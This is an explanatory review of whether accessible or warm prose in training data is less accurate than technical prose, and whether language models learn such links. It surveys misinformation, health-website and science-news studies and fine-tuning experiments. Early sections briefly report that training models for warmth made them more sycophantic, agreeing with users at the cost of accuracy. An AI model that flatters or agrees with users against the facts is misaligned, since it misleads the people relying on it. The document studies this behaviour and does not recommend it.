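# Writing Style and Factual Reliability in Language Model Training

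## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. It learns to do this from an enormous amount of human writing, which varies in accuracy and in style, from journal articles and news reports to forum arguments and notes between friends. If the chatty text contains more mistakes than the technical text, a model might learn that association and make more mistakes when someone asks it to write in a chatty style.

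Companies that build AI assistants mostly want them to be friendly and easy to follow, so it would matter a good deal if training for these qualities made them less accurate. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) found that five models made more factual errors after training for warmth. Such a result could occur because a model learned to associate a style with errors, but it could also occur because topics differ between styles, simplifying leaves things out, extra training has side effects, or the model learned to agree with people.

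Style is how something is said (wording, sentence structure, tone), as distinct from what it asserts. Linguists disagree about how fully the two can be separated. *A Survey on Representing Linguistic Style* (Wegmann, Aggazzotti and colleagues) defines style as distinctive patterns of language use that "should not chiefly measure, but can correlate with, semantic meaning". It gives the example of a person who talks more casually about American football than about ballroom dance. A register is a variety of language tied to a situation, such as a news report or an instruction page. Technical prose is written for specialists, with field vocabulary and dense sentences, while accessible prose is easy for non-specialists to read. Factual reliability is the share of checkable statements or answers that are correct.

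### From raw text to an assistant

Developers train a model in stages, and the first and largest is pretraining. It exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples, by the account in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). At each point in a text the model assigns a probability to every word that might follow. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the word that did follow becomes a little more probable. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write the quantity that pretraining minimises, the cross-entropy loss, as

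L = the average of −log p̂(x) over texts x from the training distribution,

where p̂(x) is the probability the model gives to text x. A model achieves a low loss by matching the distribution of the text, mistakes included. Developers call the result a base model: it continues text fluently, but nobody has yet shaped it into something that answers questions.

In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example prompts with good responses and train the model to imitate them, using the same kind of loss on far less data. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), this stage mostly draws out and formats abilities that the model already has. It can also teach patterns that nobody intended. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes fine-tuning data for the assistant Tülu 3 in which some ordinary questions were answered with short stories. The reply to a parent who asked how to get a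 child excited about reading opened with a story title, "Alex's Literary Adventure". The finished model had learned this link between the form of a question and the form of its answer, and it sometimes answered short, simple questions with fiction.

In preference training, raters compare pairs of responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual method, in which developers fit a reward model that predicts which response raters will prefer, then adjust the language model so that its responses get a higher predicted reward. (A variant, Direct Preference Optimization, does not use a separate reward model.) Accuracy affects this reward only to the extent that raters notice it and care about it. Developers can also reward answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

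A model can learn a link between style and truth without representing truth as such. Pretraining rewards the use of any regularity that makes the next word easier to predict, and this link may be one. Suppose a question has two possible answers. Half the passages about it are technical, and 90% of those are right; the other half are accessible, and 70% of those are right. A model that ignores style does best by giving the right answer a probability of 80% in every passage, for an average loss of 0.72 bits. A model that uses style can give it 90% in technical passages and 70% in accessible ones, which lowers the average loss to 0.68 bits. Pretraining consists largely of accumulating small reductions like this one.

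*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) suggests that the loss does not favour truth very much for its own sake. Krestnikov trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. A model that only copied these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, gave it 59%. When every error followed a single consistent false rule, the preference for correct solutions vanished at all sizes, with one exception among the rules Krestnikov tried. Krestnikov held format and surface quality constant, so the experiment does not test style directly, but a style that predicts errors would be a learnable pattern, as a consistent false rule is.

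### Accessible, informal, simple, warm

Discussions of friendly AI tend to run four properties of text together. They come apart easily enough once one looks at actual documents.

Accessibility concerns the reader. The International Plain Language Federation's *What is plain language?* defines plain language by whether the intended readers can find what they need, understand it and use it. By that definition, a writer may use any word the readers know, and plain language is not a register. The US government's *Plain Language Guide Series* treats the idea that writers must "dumb down" their content as a myth. When the intended readers are the public, plain language amounts to accessible prose.

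Informality is a matter of register, and it can be measured without testing whether readers understand the text. Heylighen and Dewaele (1995) computed a formality score that rises with nouns, adjectives, articles and prepositions and falls with pronouns, verbs and adverbs. Newspapers scored 68.1, scientific texts 65.7, novels 52.5 and recorded speech around 40, so newspapers were slightly more formal than scientific texts even though they are written for a general audience. Conversation that is informal but unintelligible to outsiders is also common, such as two engineers chatting about a server fault.

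Some definitions of formality include accuracy. *A Review of Text Style Transfer using Deep Learning* (2021), for example, lists precision and objectivity among the marks of formal style and describes informal style as "less accurate, less informative". Anyone who measures formality this way will find that formal text is more accurate, because the definition assumes it. Counting nouns and pronouns measures formality without that assumption.

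A text's simplicity depends on how much it contains and how complicated it is. *PlainMedScale* (Brocai, Papagno and Ohta, 2026) matches medical articles on the same topics at four levels of difficulty. On the causes of appendicitis, the MSD Manual for professionals describes a blockage "typically by lymphoid hyperplasia but occasionally by a fecalith" (swollen lymphatic tissue, or a hard piece of stool). The website of Britain's National Health Service, which aims at a reading age of 9 to 11, mentions "a small piece of undigested food or hard poo" and leaves out the cause that the professional text calls typical. This omission makes the simple passage less complete but not false, so a grader who counts missing detail as error will underrate the reliability of simple text. Brocai and colleagues regard omission as intrinsic to simplification, but accessible text can still include caveats. The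 MSD Manual's version for patients opens by saying that the cause is not fully understood.

Warmth is how much a text leads readers to infer friendliness and good intent. A label that reads "Do not swallow" is simple and accessible without being warm. A supervisor's encouraging comments on a thesis chapter may be both warm and highly technical.

In practice, the properties tend to occur together. *Style is NOT a single variable* (Kang and Hovy, 2019) compiled data on 15 styles, including formality, politeness, humour and emotion, and found that some depend strongly on each other in human writing. This makes experiments hard to interpret. A developer who rewrites training responses to be warmer will probably also make them less formal and perhaps shorter, so if accuracy changes, any of those differences could be the cause.

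### The four links

The worry about friendly assistants is really a chain of four claims:

1. In human text, accessible prose is less accurate than technical prose.
2. Models learn this correlation during training.
3. A model's accuracy on the same question varies with the style in which it writes.
4. Fine-tuning a model toward a style moves its accuracy too.

Each of these claims could be true while the next is false. Human text might contain the correlation, but models might not learn it because better clues to reliability are available. The usual explanation of how they would learn it comes from Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023). *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* proposes that truthful sources share recognisable features, perhaps including formality, and that a model can group such sources into one kind of speaker, or persona. *Formality is Favored* (2024) gives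 the example of novels. If their contents keep contradicting the rest of the training data, a model may learn to give novel-like text less credence. A model might also use style to judge the reliability of text it reads, but still answer equally well in every style it writes.

The last claim can be true without any of the others. Suppose fine-tuning for warmth teaches a model to agree with users. Its accuracy would fall when users are wrong, even if every friendly text on the internet were accurate. A drop in accuracy after such training is therefore weak evidence about what pretraining did. Further training can also reduce some errors that models copy from their pretraining data, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, as Kalai and colleagues note, so it does not always lower accuracy.

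### Entanglement, and how topic can imitate it

The third claim is about entanglement, a learned link by which changing a model's style also changes its accuracy on the same question. For a fixed question q,

entanglement(q) = P(correct | technical, q) − P(correct | accessible, q).

To estimate the effect of style on accuracy, an experimenter asks the same model the same question many times, requesting technical prose in half the trials and accessible prose in the other half. The experimenter then subtracts the share of correct answers in accessible prose from the share in technical prose. A value of 0.05 means five more errors per hundred answers in accessible prose than in technical prose. Zero means that style makes no difference, and a negative value means that the accessible answers are correct more often.

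The definition is useful because it holds the question fixed. In a hypothetical collection of texts on settled and disputed topics, 95% of statements on settled topics are right and 60% of those on disputed topics are right, whatever the style. The styles differ only in which topics people use them to write about.

| | Technical text | Accessible text |
|---|---|---|
| Share on settled topics | 80% | 20% |
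| Share on disputed topics | 20% | 80% |
| Accuracy on settled topics | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy on disputed topics | 60% | 60% |
| Overall accuracy | 88% | 67% |

The overall figures are weighted averages, 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 = 88 for technical text and 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 60 = 67 for accessible text. The gap is 21 points overall but zero within each topic, and rewriting every accessible passage in technical prose would not correct any errors.

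In this collection, style adds no information about accuracy once the topic is known. A model given only the style of a passage would do well to favour technical text, but a question normally reveals its topic, so a model that fitted these data well should show no entanglement. A poorly fitted model might still use style as a shortcut, so topic differences in the data do not guarantee that a model will be free of entanglement.

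If specialists write mostly about disputed matters, the overall rates could also hide a real disadvantage of accessible prose. In either case, the remedy is to compare texts on the same topic, as Brocai and colleagues did for readability.

### When a correlation changes the answer

Even a real correlation between style and correctness within a single question need not produce wrong answers. In the earlier invented question, 90% of technical passages and 70% of accessible passages are right. A model that has learned those proportions exactly and always gives the most likely answer will be correct in both styles, because most passages in each style are right. Entanglement on this question is therefore zero, even though the model has learned the correlation.

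Style can change the most likely answer from right to wrong only if accessible text is wrong more often than right on that question and technical text is not. With more than two possible answers, a single wrong answer must also be more common than the right one. If 40% of accessible passages are right and the other 60% are split evenly among three mistakes, the right answer is still the most common, since each mistake appears in only 20%.

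Assistants often don't pick the likeliest answer, however. They sample, which means drawing an answer at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours the front-runner. At temperature 1 the model uses its probabilities as they stand. At 0.5 it squares them and rescales them to add up to one. For the same invented question:

| How the model chooses | Correct in technical prose | Correct in accessible prose | Entanglement |
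|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest answer | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | 98.8% | 84.5% | 14.3 points |
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 90% | 70% | 20 points |

Sampling can add errors on questions where the most likely answer is right in both styles, so two experimenters could measure quite different amounts of entanglement in the same model.

Chess is a real example of the same arithmetic. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on games by human players below a fixed rating. Models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 or 1300 played at about 1500 when the temperature was close to zero, because choosing the most likely move works like a majority vote in which individual blunders cancel out. The advantage depended on both low temperature and variety in the data. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them,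 and Zhang and colleagues link this failure to less diverse games.

A model that learns whichever answer is most common is not protected from error when most of its sources make the same mistake. In Krestnikov's experiments, when solutions following a consistent false rule outnumbered correct ones by 60 to 40, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. At 80 to 20, it did so in 90%. If a model does give worse answers in accessible prose because of its training text, popular misconceptions are the first thing to check, since accessible text repeats them in much the same form and technical text mostly avoids them.

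## Whether accessible writing is in fact less accurate

An ideal test of the first claim would collect many accounts of the same facts, check every statement in them, and measure the style of each account separately. Most of the relevant research had other aims, such as detecting fake news, assessing whether patients can understand health websites, and tracing how science stories become exaggerated. All of it bears on the claim, but the comparisons vary considerably in how well they hold topic constant.

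### Fake news and reliable news

*This Just In* (Horne and Adalı, 2017) compared real and fake articles about US politics in two collections. The first held 36 real and 35 fake stories that had spread widely on Facebook before the 2016 election. The second held 75 real, 75 fake and 75 satirical stories from outlets such as the BBC, Infowars and The Onion. In both collections the fake articles were shorter than the real ones, used shorter and more common words, and contained fewer quotations.

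Reading difficulty gave a less consistent result. In the second collection, fake articles required a slightly lower school grade. In the first, the grade levels did not differ significantly, and the fake articles had the more deeply nested sentences. Horne and Adalı also describe fake articles as more repetitive, but their own table points the other way, since the ratio of distinct words to total words was higher in the fake articles. (That ratio tends to be high in any short text, because the writer has had less room to repeat words.)

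Horne and Adalı tested how well such features separate the two kinds of article by training a simple classifier on four of them: the number of nouns, the distinct-word ratio, the word count and the number of quotations. In the second collection it sorted 71% of articles correctly, against 50% for guessing. A similar classifier that used only headlines reached 78%. The two kinds of article do differ, but not enough for the first classifier to separate them reliably, and two of its features, length and quotations, have little to do with how easy a text is to read. The first classifier was much better at telling satire from real news (91%), which suggests that it was detecting genre at least as much as truth.

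The labels also depend on the outlet's reputation as well as the story's truth. Horne and Adalı counted a story as real if it was true and came from a trusted outlet, and as fake if it was false and came from a known fake news site. *Predicting Factuality of Reporting and Bias of News Media Sources* (2018) reports that most research on detecting fake news labels the outlet and assumes that the label holds for every article in it. Comparisons based on outlet labels can't show whether the plainer articles within a single newspaper are less accurate. Horne and Adalı kept the broad topic constant by using only political articles, but they did not pair real and fake accounts of the same event.

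A much larger 2022 study by Carrasco-Farré, of ESADE Business School, found similar differences in vocabulary and reading level. It compared reliable news with several kinds of misinformation across more than 92,000 articles. The misinformation had 15% less diverse vocabulary and was grammatically simpler, as measured by a readability score. Topic may explain some of the difference, because some of the categories, such as junk science, are partly defined by their subject. Another category, hate speech, is objectionable for reasons other than inaccuracy. Reali (2025), in *Fake News are Easier, More Emotional and Less Complex*, found a similar pattern in Spanish, so it is probably not specific to English.

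However, fake news is a special case of accessible writing, because its writers want clicks from people scrolling quickly and have no facts to explain. A hoax about a politician and a friendly explanation of photosynthesis may both be easy to read, but the hoax's falsehood is poor evidence that the explanation is inaccurate.

### From paper to press release to newspaper

Research on science news comes closer to the ideal test, because it compares several accounts of one finding. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases issued by 20 leading UK universities in 2011 with the research papers behind them and with 668 news stories. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the comparison for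 research from 2014 and 2015. Both papers looked for exaggeration in advice to readers, claims about cause and effect, and conclusions about humans drawn from studies of mice or other non-human subjects.

*Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) reports that exaggeration in the news was strongly associated with exaggeration in the press release. Many of the overstatements were already in the releases, which scientists approve, before journalists became involved. This is the best evidence that something goes wrong when people retell technical work for outsiders, because the topic and the underlying result stay the same.

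Plain wording does not seem to make writing less accurate. Suppose a paper reports that people who drink more tea have fewer strokes. A press release that says "tea prevents strokes" turns a correlation into a cause, but it could say "tea drinkers have fewer strokes" and be just as easy to read without making that mistake. Press officers can apparently learn to do this. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, found that causal overstatement fell after earlier research on health news, although press officers were still writing for the same audience. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes of the fall. Exaggeration also did not appear to win universities more coverage.

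The studies are limited as evidence about the first claim because they treat the paper as the standard of truth. A press release can match the paper or be less accurate, but it can never be more accurate, and a release that faithfully repeats a paper's error counts as correct. The studies therefore measure what people distort in retelling and can't show how often the technical prose was wrong to begin with. They also coded exaggeration rather than reading ease, so they compare styles only by comparing genres.

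### Health websites

Medical researchers have graded websites about many conditions, often for both quality and reading level. *Content accuracy and readability of dietary advice available on webpages* (Fappa and Micheli, 2024) reviewed 29 studies of diet pages, 13 of which measured readability. Most of those studies used formulas that estimate difficulty from the length of words and sentences, sometimes expressing it as a US school grade.

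In the review, accuracy and readability are not closely related. Bernard and colleagues found that searching for "medical nutrition therapy for diabetes" led to pages at about a grade 11.5 reading level, while "how to eat with diabetes" led to pages at about grade 6.4. The harder pages scored 13.0 out of 30 for quality and the easier ones 10.0, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sutherland and colleagues compared general advice on healthy eating from a US government health portal with what ordinary search engines returned. The portal's pages were clearly more accurate (2.63 out of 3, against 1.84) and, if anything, easier to read.

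Sidnell and Nestel found that pages of pregnancy advice on supplements were harder to read than pages on foods to avoid. They rated 29% of the supplement pages inaccurate, compared with 9% of the pages on foods to avoid, but the share of accurate pages did not differ significantly between themes.

A page's publisher and topic both seem to predict its accuracy better than its reading level does. Commercial sites were generally less accurate than non-profit ones, with some exceptions, and institutional sites and encyclopaedias scored well. Across most dietary topics, 16% to 49.6% of sites gave information that was inconsistent with guidelines or of poor quality, compared with 54% to 94% for weight loss. Someone who pooled all these pages and ignored topic could easily mistake the inaccuracy of weight-loss pages for an effect of style, the same confusion that the invented table of settled and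 disputed topics illustrated.

Studies of a single condition avoid that problem, and several report a correlation directly. *Assessing the readability and quality of online written information on epistaxis* (Almansoor, Abrar and Raja, 2024) covers 37 pages about nosebleeds and reports a correlation of −0.15 between quality and reading ease (p = 0.36), meaning that better pages were slightly harder to read. *Evaluation of the Accuracy, Credibility, and Readability of Statin-Related Websites* covers 20 sites about cholesterol-lowering drugs and reports no significant correlation with accuracy. *Assessing the Readability, Quality, and Reliability of Online Patient Information Materials* likewise reports none for pages on age-related muscle loss.

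These samples are small enough that the null results could have missed a modest disadvantage for easy pages. With 37 pages, a correlation has to reach about 0.33 in size to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and with 20 it has to reach about 0.44.

Some reviews of online health information found an inverse relationship between quality and readability. *Online Patient Education Materials on Iron Deficiency Anemia* reports that the highest-quality pages were the least readable. *Evaluating the Quality and Readability of Online Health Information* describes the same pattern for snapping hip syndrome, a condition in which the hip clicks as it moves, and attributes the pattern to the complex vocabulary and thorough explanations of good medical pages.

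But "quality" scores in this literature often measure something other than accuracy. A popular instrument called DISCERN has 16 questions, each scored from 1 to 5, including whether a page gives its sources, describes the risks of treatment and mentions areas of uncertainty. *Quality and readability of online patient education materials for trigeminal Neuralgia* breaks down the scores by question for 22 pages about that condition, a severe facial pain. The pages averaged only 1.61 on whether they explained what happens without treatment. As with the simplified appendicitis page, a low score may reflect what a page leaves out rather than anything false in it. Where higher-scoring pages are harder to read, part of the reason may be that they contain more information.

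### Facts and expertise across the web

News and medicine are small parts of what models train on. *QuRating* (Wettig, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) covered a broad pretraining corpus of web pages, books, code and papers. The researchers used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to compare about 250,000 pairs of short passages on each of four qualities: how "polished and beautiful" the writing style was, how many facts and trivia the passage contained, how much educational value it had and how much expertise it took to understand.

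All four judgements correlated positively with one another. Most of the correlations were between 0.45 and 0.55, so one rating typically accounts for about a quarter of the variance in another. The correlation between writing style and required expertise was 0.29, which corresponds to about 8%. In this corpus, passages that need expertise also tend to contain more facts, but beautiful writing and difficult writing overlap only a little. Good style here includes both literary and academic prose, so it isn't the opposite of accessibility or informality.

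These numbers don't establish a link between technical style and truth, because they are a model's ratings of how much fact a passage contains. Wettig and colleagues asked for specific facts and obscure trivia, and they found that the word "trivia" helped the model pick out facts about niche topics and fictional worlds. A detailed family tree of fictional characters would therefore rate highly, as would made-up statistics if the model didn't notice they were false. Topic also varied, since most of the pairs came from random documents. A single model supplied all four ratings, so a high rating for one quality may have raised the others.

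### Plain and correct, technical and wrong

Wikipedia's articles on drugs show how an account for general readers can leave out detail without becoming false. *Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia* compares the German-language articles on 100 drugs with standard pharmacology textbooks' coverage of the same drugs. The articles were 99.7% accurate and 83.8% complete. They were least complete on pharmacokinetics (how the body absorbs and removes a drug), covering 68% of the textbook material. Results for the English version were similar.

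Wikipedia, however, is only a partial example of plain writing. *Situating Wikipedia as a health information resource in various contexts*, a review of the research, puts its easiest health articles at around ninth-grade level, and some studies rate its medical content at college level. Web pages about objects stuck in the ear, nose or throat are better examples. In *Evaluation of the Quality and Readability of Web-Based Information Regarding Foreign Bodies*, 41 of 73 pages were at or below the recommended sixth-grade level, and quality did not correlate with readability. With 73 pages, the study could have detected a correlation of about 0.23.

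Some papers written in technical prose also report invented data. The social psychologist Diederik Stapel published dozens of papers, many of them fraudulent. Markowitz and Hancock (2014), in *Linguistic Traces of a Scientific Fraud*, compared 24 of his fraudulent papers with 25 genuine ones. The author and field were the same in both sets, but the fraudulent papers used more of the vocabulary that makes a text look scientific, namely terms for methods and investigation and expressions of certainty.

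Fraudsters can also pay for competent writing. *How Naunyn-Schmiedeberg's Archives of Pharmacology deals with fraudulent papers from paper mills* describes the journal's experience with businesses that sell fabricated research. The English in the fake papers was generally decent and passed the journal's language check, but the emails that came with them were in extremely poor English. The journal's editors concluded that the mills employed more proficient writers for the papers than for the correspondence.

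Studies comparing information for and against vaccination give mixed evidence. *Comparing the quality of pro- and anti-vaccination online information* found that most pages were above the average American reading level, so difficult prose was not limited to the pro-vaccination side. However, a Japanese study described in *An Analysis of the Readability of Public-Facing Information* found that messages against the influenza vaccine were easier to read than messages in favour of it, whether or not health professionals had written the favourable ones.

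One disgraced psychologist and one journal's bad experience aren't enough to estimate what share of technical statements are false, though that share is probably lower than on fake news sites. These cases do show that technical style is easy to imitate, which limits how far a model could rely on it as a sign of accuracy.

### Which property goes with error

The evidence supports a weak correlation between accessible writing and lower accuracy, and its strength depends heavily on the comparison. Fake news is usually easier to read than reputable news, but among pages on a single medical topic the correlation between readability and quality is mostly too small to detect. Readability formulas are also only a rough proxy for accessibility, because they don't test whether readers understand the text. None of the studies measured the share of correct statements in technical and accessible accounts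 of the same question, so they can't directly test the first claim. The 90% and 70% in the earlier example are therefore still invented, and the studies don't suggest that a gap of that size is typical.

Simple writing is more clearly linked to missing information than to inaccuracy. An omission becomes an error when it removes a qualification the claim needs, as when "associated with" becomes "causes". Leaving out how the liver breaks down a drug does less harm.

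The evidence on informality is thin. In Horne and Adalı's second collection, fake articles had fewer nouns and more adverbs and personal pronouns than real ones, differences that lower Heylighen and Dewaele's formality score. The two groups did not differ in swearing. The first collection did not show the noun, adverb and pronoun differences in the body of the articles.

There is almost no evidence on whether warm writing is less accurate, and what exists doesn't suggest that friendly text tends to be false. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, cites a review in which 14 of 15 studies found more emotional argument in health misinformation than in factual text. But the emotions in misinformation are mostly unpleasant. The same statement cites research on more than 125,000 news stories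 on Twitter, where false stories provoked more surprise, fear and disgust. *Linguistic patterns in pandemic-related content* found more fear-related words in false accounts of COVID-19, and Carrasco-Farré found misinformation to be ten times as negative as reliable news. The real articles in Horne and Adalı's first collection expressed stronger positive emotion than the fake ones. If a model learned from this material to treat emotional writing as unreliable, the evidence would better justify doing so for an angry post than for a kind one.

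## How a model learns which styles to believe

If accessible prose is somewhat less accurate than technical prose, a model could lower its loss a little by learning to treat them differently. Researchers can't easily tell whether a finished model does this, because they don't know which training documents it learned a given fact from. They have therefore invented facts, written them up in several styles and trained models on those documents.

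*Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, Nanjing University, 2024) reports the central experiment. When a formal training text contradicted an informal one, the model more often learned the formal text's claim.

### Two biographies of the same person

Li and colleagues made up 1,000 people and gave each a birth date, a birthplace, a university, a major and an employer. With help from GPT-4, they wrote 50 short biography templates in each style, with gaps for the name and the five facts. One newspaper-style biography of "Olivia Hamilton" opens "Born on May 29, 2012 in Nanjing, China". A novel-style one opens "Once upon a time, specifically on October 22, 1803" and gives her birthplace as Paris.

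To compare two styles, the researchers created two incompatible sets of facts about each person. They put one set into five randomly chosen templates in the first style and the other into five templates in the second, so both sets appeared equally often in the training data. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, on the biographies for five epochs (complete passes through the data).

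The test consisted of short, plain sentences such as "Olivia Hamilton's birthday is", completed once with the date from style A and once with the date from style B. The preference score is the share of these pairs in which the model gives style A's version the higher probability:

Pr(A, B) = (1/N) × Σ 1[p(s_A) > p(s_B)]

Here N is the number of pairs, p(s_A) is the probability of the sentence with style A's fact, and 1[...] equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Newspapers scored 63.9% against novels, which means the model gave the newspaper's version a higher probability in about 64 of every 100 pairs. The score does not depend on how much higher that probability was. It also does not measure accuracy, since Olivia Hamilton does not exist and neither birthday is right.

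All scores below are percentages, and 50 means indifference.

| Comparison | Average | Birth date | Birthplace | University | Major | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers over novels | 63.9 | 80.1 | 58.2 | 62.6 | 63.7 | 55.0 |
| Scientific reports over novels | 61.8 | 75.5 | 53.4 | 57.2 | 62.6 | 60.2 |
| Newspapers over social media | 60.7 | 77.6 | 58.5 | 61.3 | 53.7 | 52.5 |
| Good over poor spelling | 59.5 | 74.5 | 66.3 | 54.4 | 48.1 | 54.0 |
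| Scientific reports over social media | 59.1 | 76.0 | 55.5 | 54.3 | 55.8 | 54.3 |
| Newspapers over scientific reports | 50.3 | 48.3 | 49.1 | 55.5 | 48.5 | 50.3 |
| Social media over novels | 50.2 | 52.9 | 51.4 | 46.2 | 54.7 | 45.8 |

The model favoured newspapers and scientific reports equally, and preferred both to novels and social media. This matters for the question about friendly assistants because newspapers are written in accessible prose. The preference is for formality, and nothing in the experiment suggests that a model discounts text because a non-specialist can read it. However, none of the comparisons tested warmth separately.

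Birth dates account for much of the effect. Without them, the averages in the first five rows fall to between 55% and 60%. Li and colleagues give no error margins, so scores of 53% or 54% are hard to interpret. If each column is based on 1,000 pairs, one per person, chance alone could move a score by about 3 points in either direction.

Scores based on pairs can mislead in another way. In one of Krestnikov's experiments with small models, adding a second false rule to the training data raised the correct solution's win rate in paired comparisons from 47% to 79%, but its share of the total probability stayed at 48%. The false solutions had split their probability between two forms, so each was easier to beat. The comparisons in the table avoid this problem because each style supplies exactly one version of each fact.

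The preference also appeared in other models, but its size varied. Pythia-6.9B, an English model from another developer, favoured newspapers over social media in 77.3% of pairs but good spelling over poor spelling in only 53.3%. Two Chinese models, tested on translated templates, favoured newspapers over social media in 57.2% and 60.1% of pairs. Within the Pythia family, the preference for newspapers grew with model size. Li and colleagues also tested ten styles at once, each giving different facts about the same people, and the more formal styles (textbooks, newspapers, scientific reports and Wikipedia) were again favoured most.

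### Agreement with the rest of the data

Li and colleagues suggest that the preference arises because a model learns during pretraining which features mark text that agrees with the rest of its data, and later gives more weight to new text with those features. Newspapers, for example, mostly agree with one another and with encyclopaedias about who governs France.

To test the idea, the researchers needed a feature the model had not seen in pretraining, so they invented two groups of newspaper names, A and B. They opened each biography with "According to" and one of the names. The rest of the text came from neutral templates, so only the name distinguished group A biographies from group B biographies.

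They also divided the fictional people into an evidence set and a test set. For each person in the evidence set, the training data included one biography from a newspaper in group A, a conflicting one from a newspaper in group B, m unattributed biographies that agreed with A's, and n that agreed with B's. For each person in the test set, it included only the two conflicting biographies. Nothing in the data about a test person favoured either version, so the model could prefer A's only by applying what it had learned from the evidence set.

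With equal support (m:n = 5:5), the preference score on the test set stayed close to 50%. As support shifted towards A, the model increasingly favoured A's version for all five attributes. At 9:1, the preference grew gradually and levelled off around the tenth epoch, so the model needed a lot of repetition to learn it.

A harder version attributed every biography to the same paper, "Global News", with a volume number below 1,000 for group A and above 1,000 for group B. The model still developed the preference, even though memorising a few names no longer helped and it had to relate each number to 1,000.

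The position of the name also mattered. The model's internal representations of biographies from the two groups separated when the researchers put the names at the beginning, but not when they put them at the end. These models process text from left to right, so a name at the end of a biography cannot affect how they process what comes before it.

Finally, the researchers applied the method to real styles. Without supporting biographies, LLaMA-2 strongly favoured newspapers over novels, as before. The preference disappeared when support was balanced and reversed when support favoured the novels' version 9:1. One round of fine-tuning on invented biographies was thus enough to reverse a preference from pretraining. This makes the consistency hypothesis more plausible, but it doesn't establish where the original preference came from, because agreement with other data can remove a preference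 that something else produced.

### Easier to learn, or more credible?

Alternatively, formal biographies may simply be easier to learn from. The newspaper template puts the date right after "Born on", while the novel surrounds it with scene-setting. Models have presumably also trained on many more newspaper-like biographies than novels that list somebody's university, major and employer. If a model learns the newspaper's version faster, it will assign that version a higher probability after five epochs, even if credibility plays no role.

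Some of Li and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They trained LLaMA-2 on one style at a time, with no conflicting facts, and tested it with multiple-choice questions. It learned faster from newspapers and scientific reports than from the other styles, and ended up more accurate. The researchers count this as further evidence of a preference, but easier templates would have the same effect. The large scores for birth dates also fit the explanation. A birth date could take 67,200 values and each other attribute only 100, so dates were probably the hardest facts to memorise, and the ease of the template should matter most for them.

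Presentation can affect how well a model learns facts even when its training texts don't contradict each other. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) wrote up invented events as news articles, social media feeds, encyclopaedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts, then trained Llama and Gemma models on them. The models learned least from structured lists of the facts, though lists might seem the easiest format. There were far fewer lists than documents, so the models also saw each list more often. Leaving out all the news articles, or all the blog posts, made little difference to how well the models answered questions. News therefore did not seem uniquely effective, although the other four styles still covered the same events.

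But ease of learning can't explain everything. A preference developed even though biographies from the two groups of invented newspapers differed only in a name. The templates for novels also didn't become any simpler when the researchers gave the novels' version more support. The experiments therefore show fairly convincingly that a model can learn to favour features that signal agreement. They are less convincing about whether LLaMA-2's existing preference for formality came from the same process.

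Texts that agree with the majority can still be wrong. If most texts on a subject repeat the same mistake, the hypothesis implies that a model will give more weight to the features those texts share. Krestnikov found that models failed to filter out consistent errors in mathematics, and the same failure appeared with ordinary prose. After training on equal numbers of real Wikipedia paragraphs and copies in which every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo", the models favoured the true version of a new paragraph in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

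### While learning or while answering

A preference for formal text would affect a model's own writing differently depending on when it operates. If it operates during learning, the model takes in more facts from formal sources and can then repeat them in any style. Even its chatty answers would be more reliable, because it had given chatty sources little weight. If the preference operates when the model answers, the model may have stored both versions of a fact and may give the less reliable one when it writes in a less reliable-sounding style, which would be entanglement. The results of two papers from 2023 suggest different answers about which of these happens.

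Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced most of the names with random strings. Cleopatra might become "xyz". Some training texts were questions and answers about these aliases, such as what xyz did, with the answer "queen". Other texts defined an alias, and each definition began with one of two tags, also random strings. Definitions with the reliable tag always matched the answers elsewhere in the data, while those with the unreliable tag never did. For example, "abc" might be defined as Socrates under the unreliable tag when the answers about abc described somebody else.

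After training Pythia-2.8B on this material, the researchers trained it on definitions of new aliases, without any questions or answers. All the definitions were correct, but some had the reliable tag and others the unreliable one. The model then answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. Its earlier training had changed how much it learned from later text, an effect the researchers call implicit meta-learning. The difference was small but held up over 20 runs, and among the Pythia models it first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters.

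A tag could even outweigh direct evidence. In one variation, the tags were right for only 95% of the people, so the reliable tag sometimes introduced a false definition and the unreliable tag a true one. The model absorbed the false definitions with the reliable tag better than the true definitions with the unreliable tag, even though its training data included answers that contradicted the false ones. If formality worked like such a tag, a model could learn an error from a formal text despite evidence that should have corrected it.

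Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found that, when they asked directly which person an alias stood for, the model did better on definitions with a third tag it had never seen before than on definitions with the reliable tag. A simple account of trust does not predict this result, and they could not explain it. When they combined the two stages of training, the model did better with the reliable tag.

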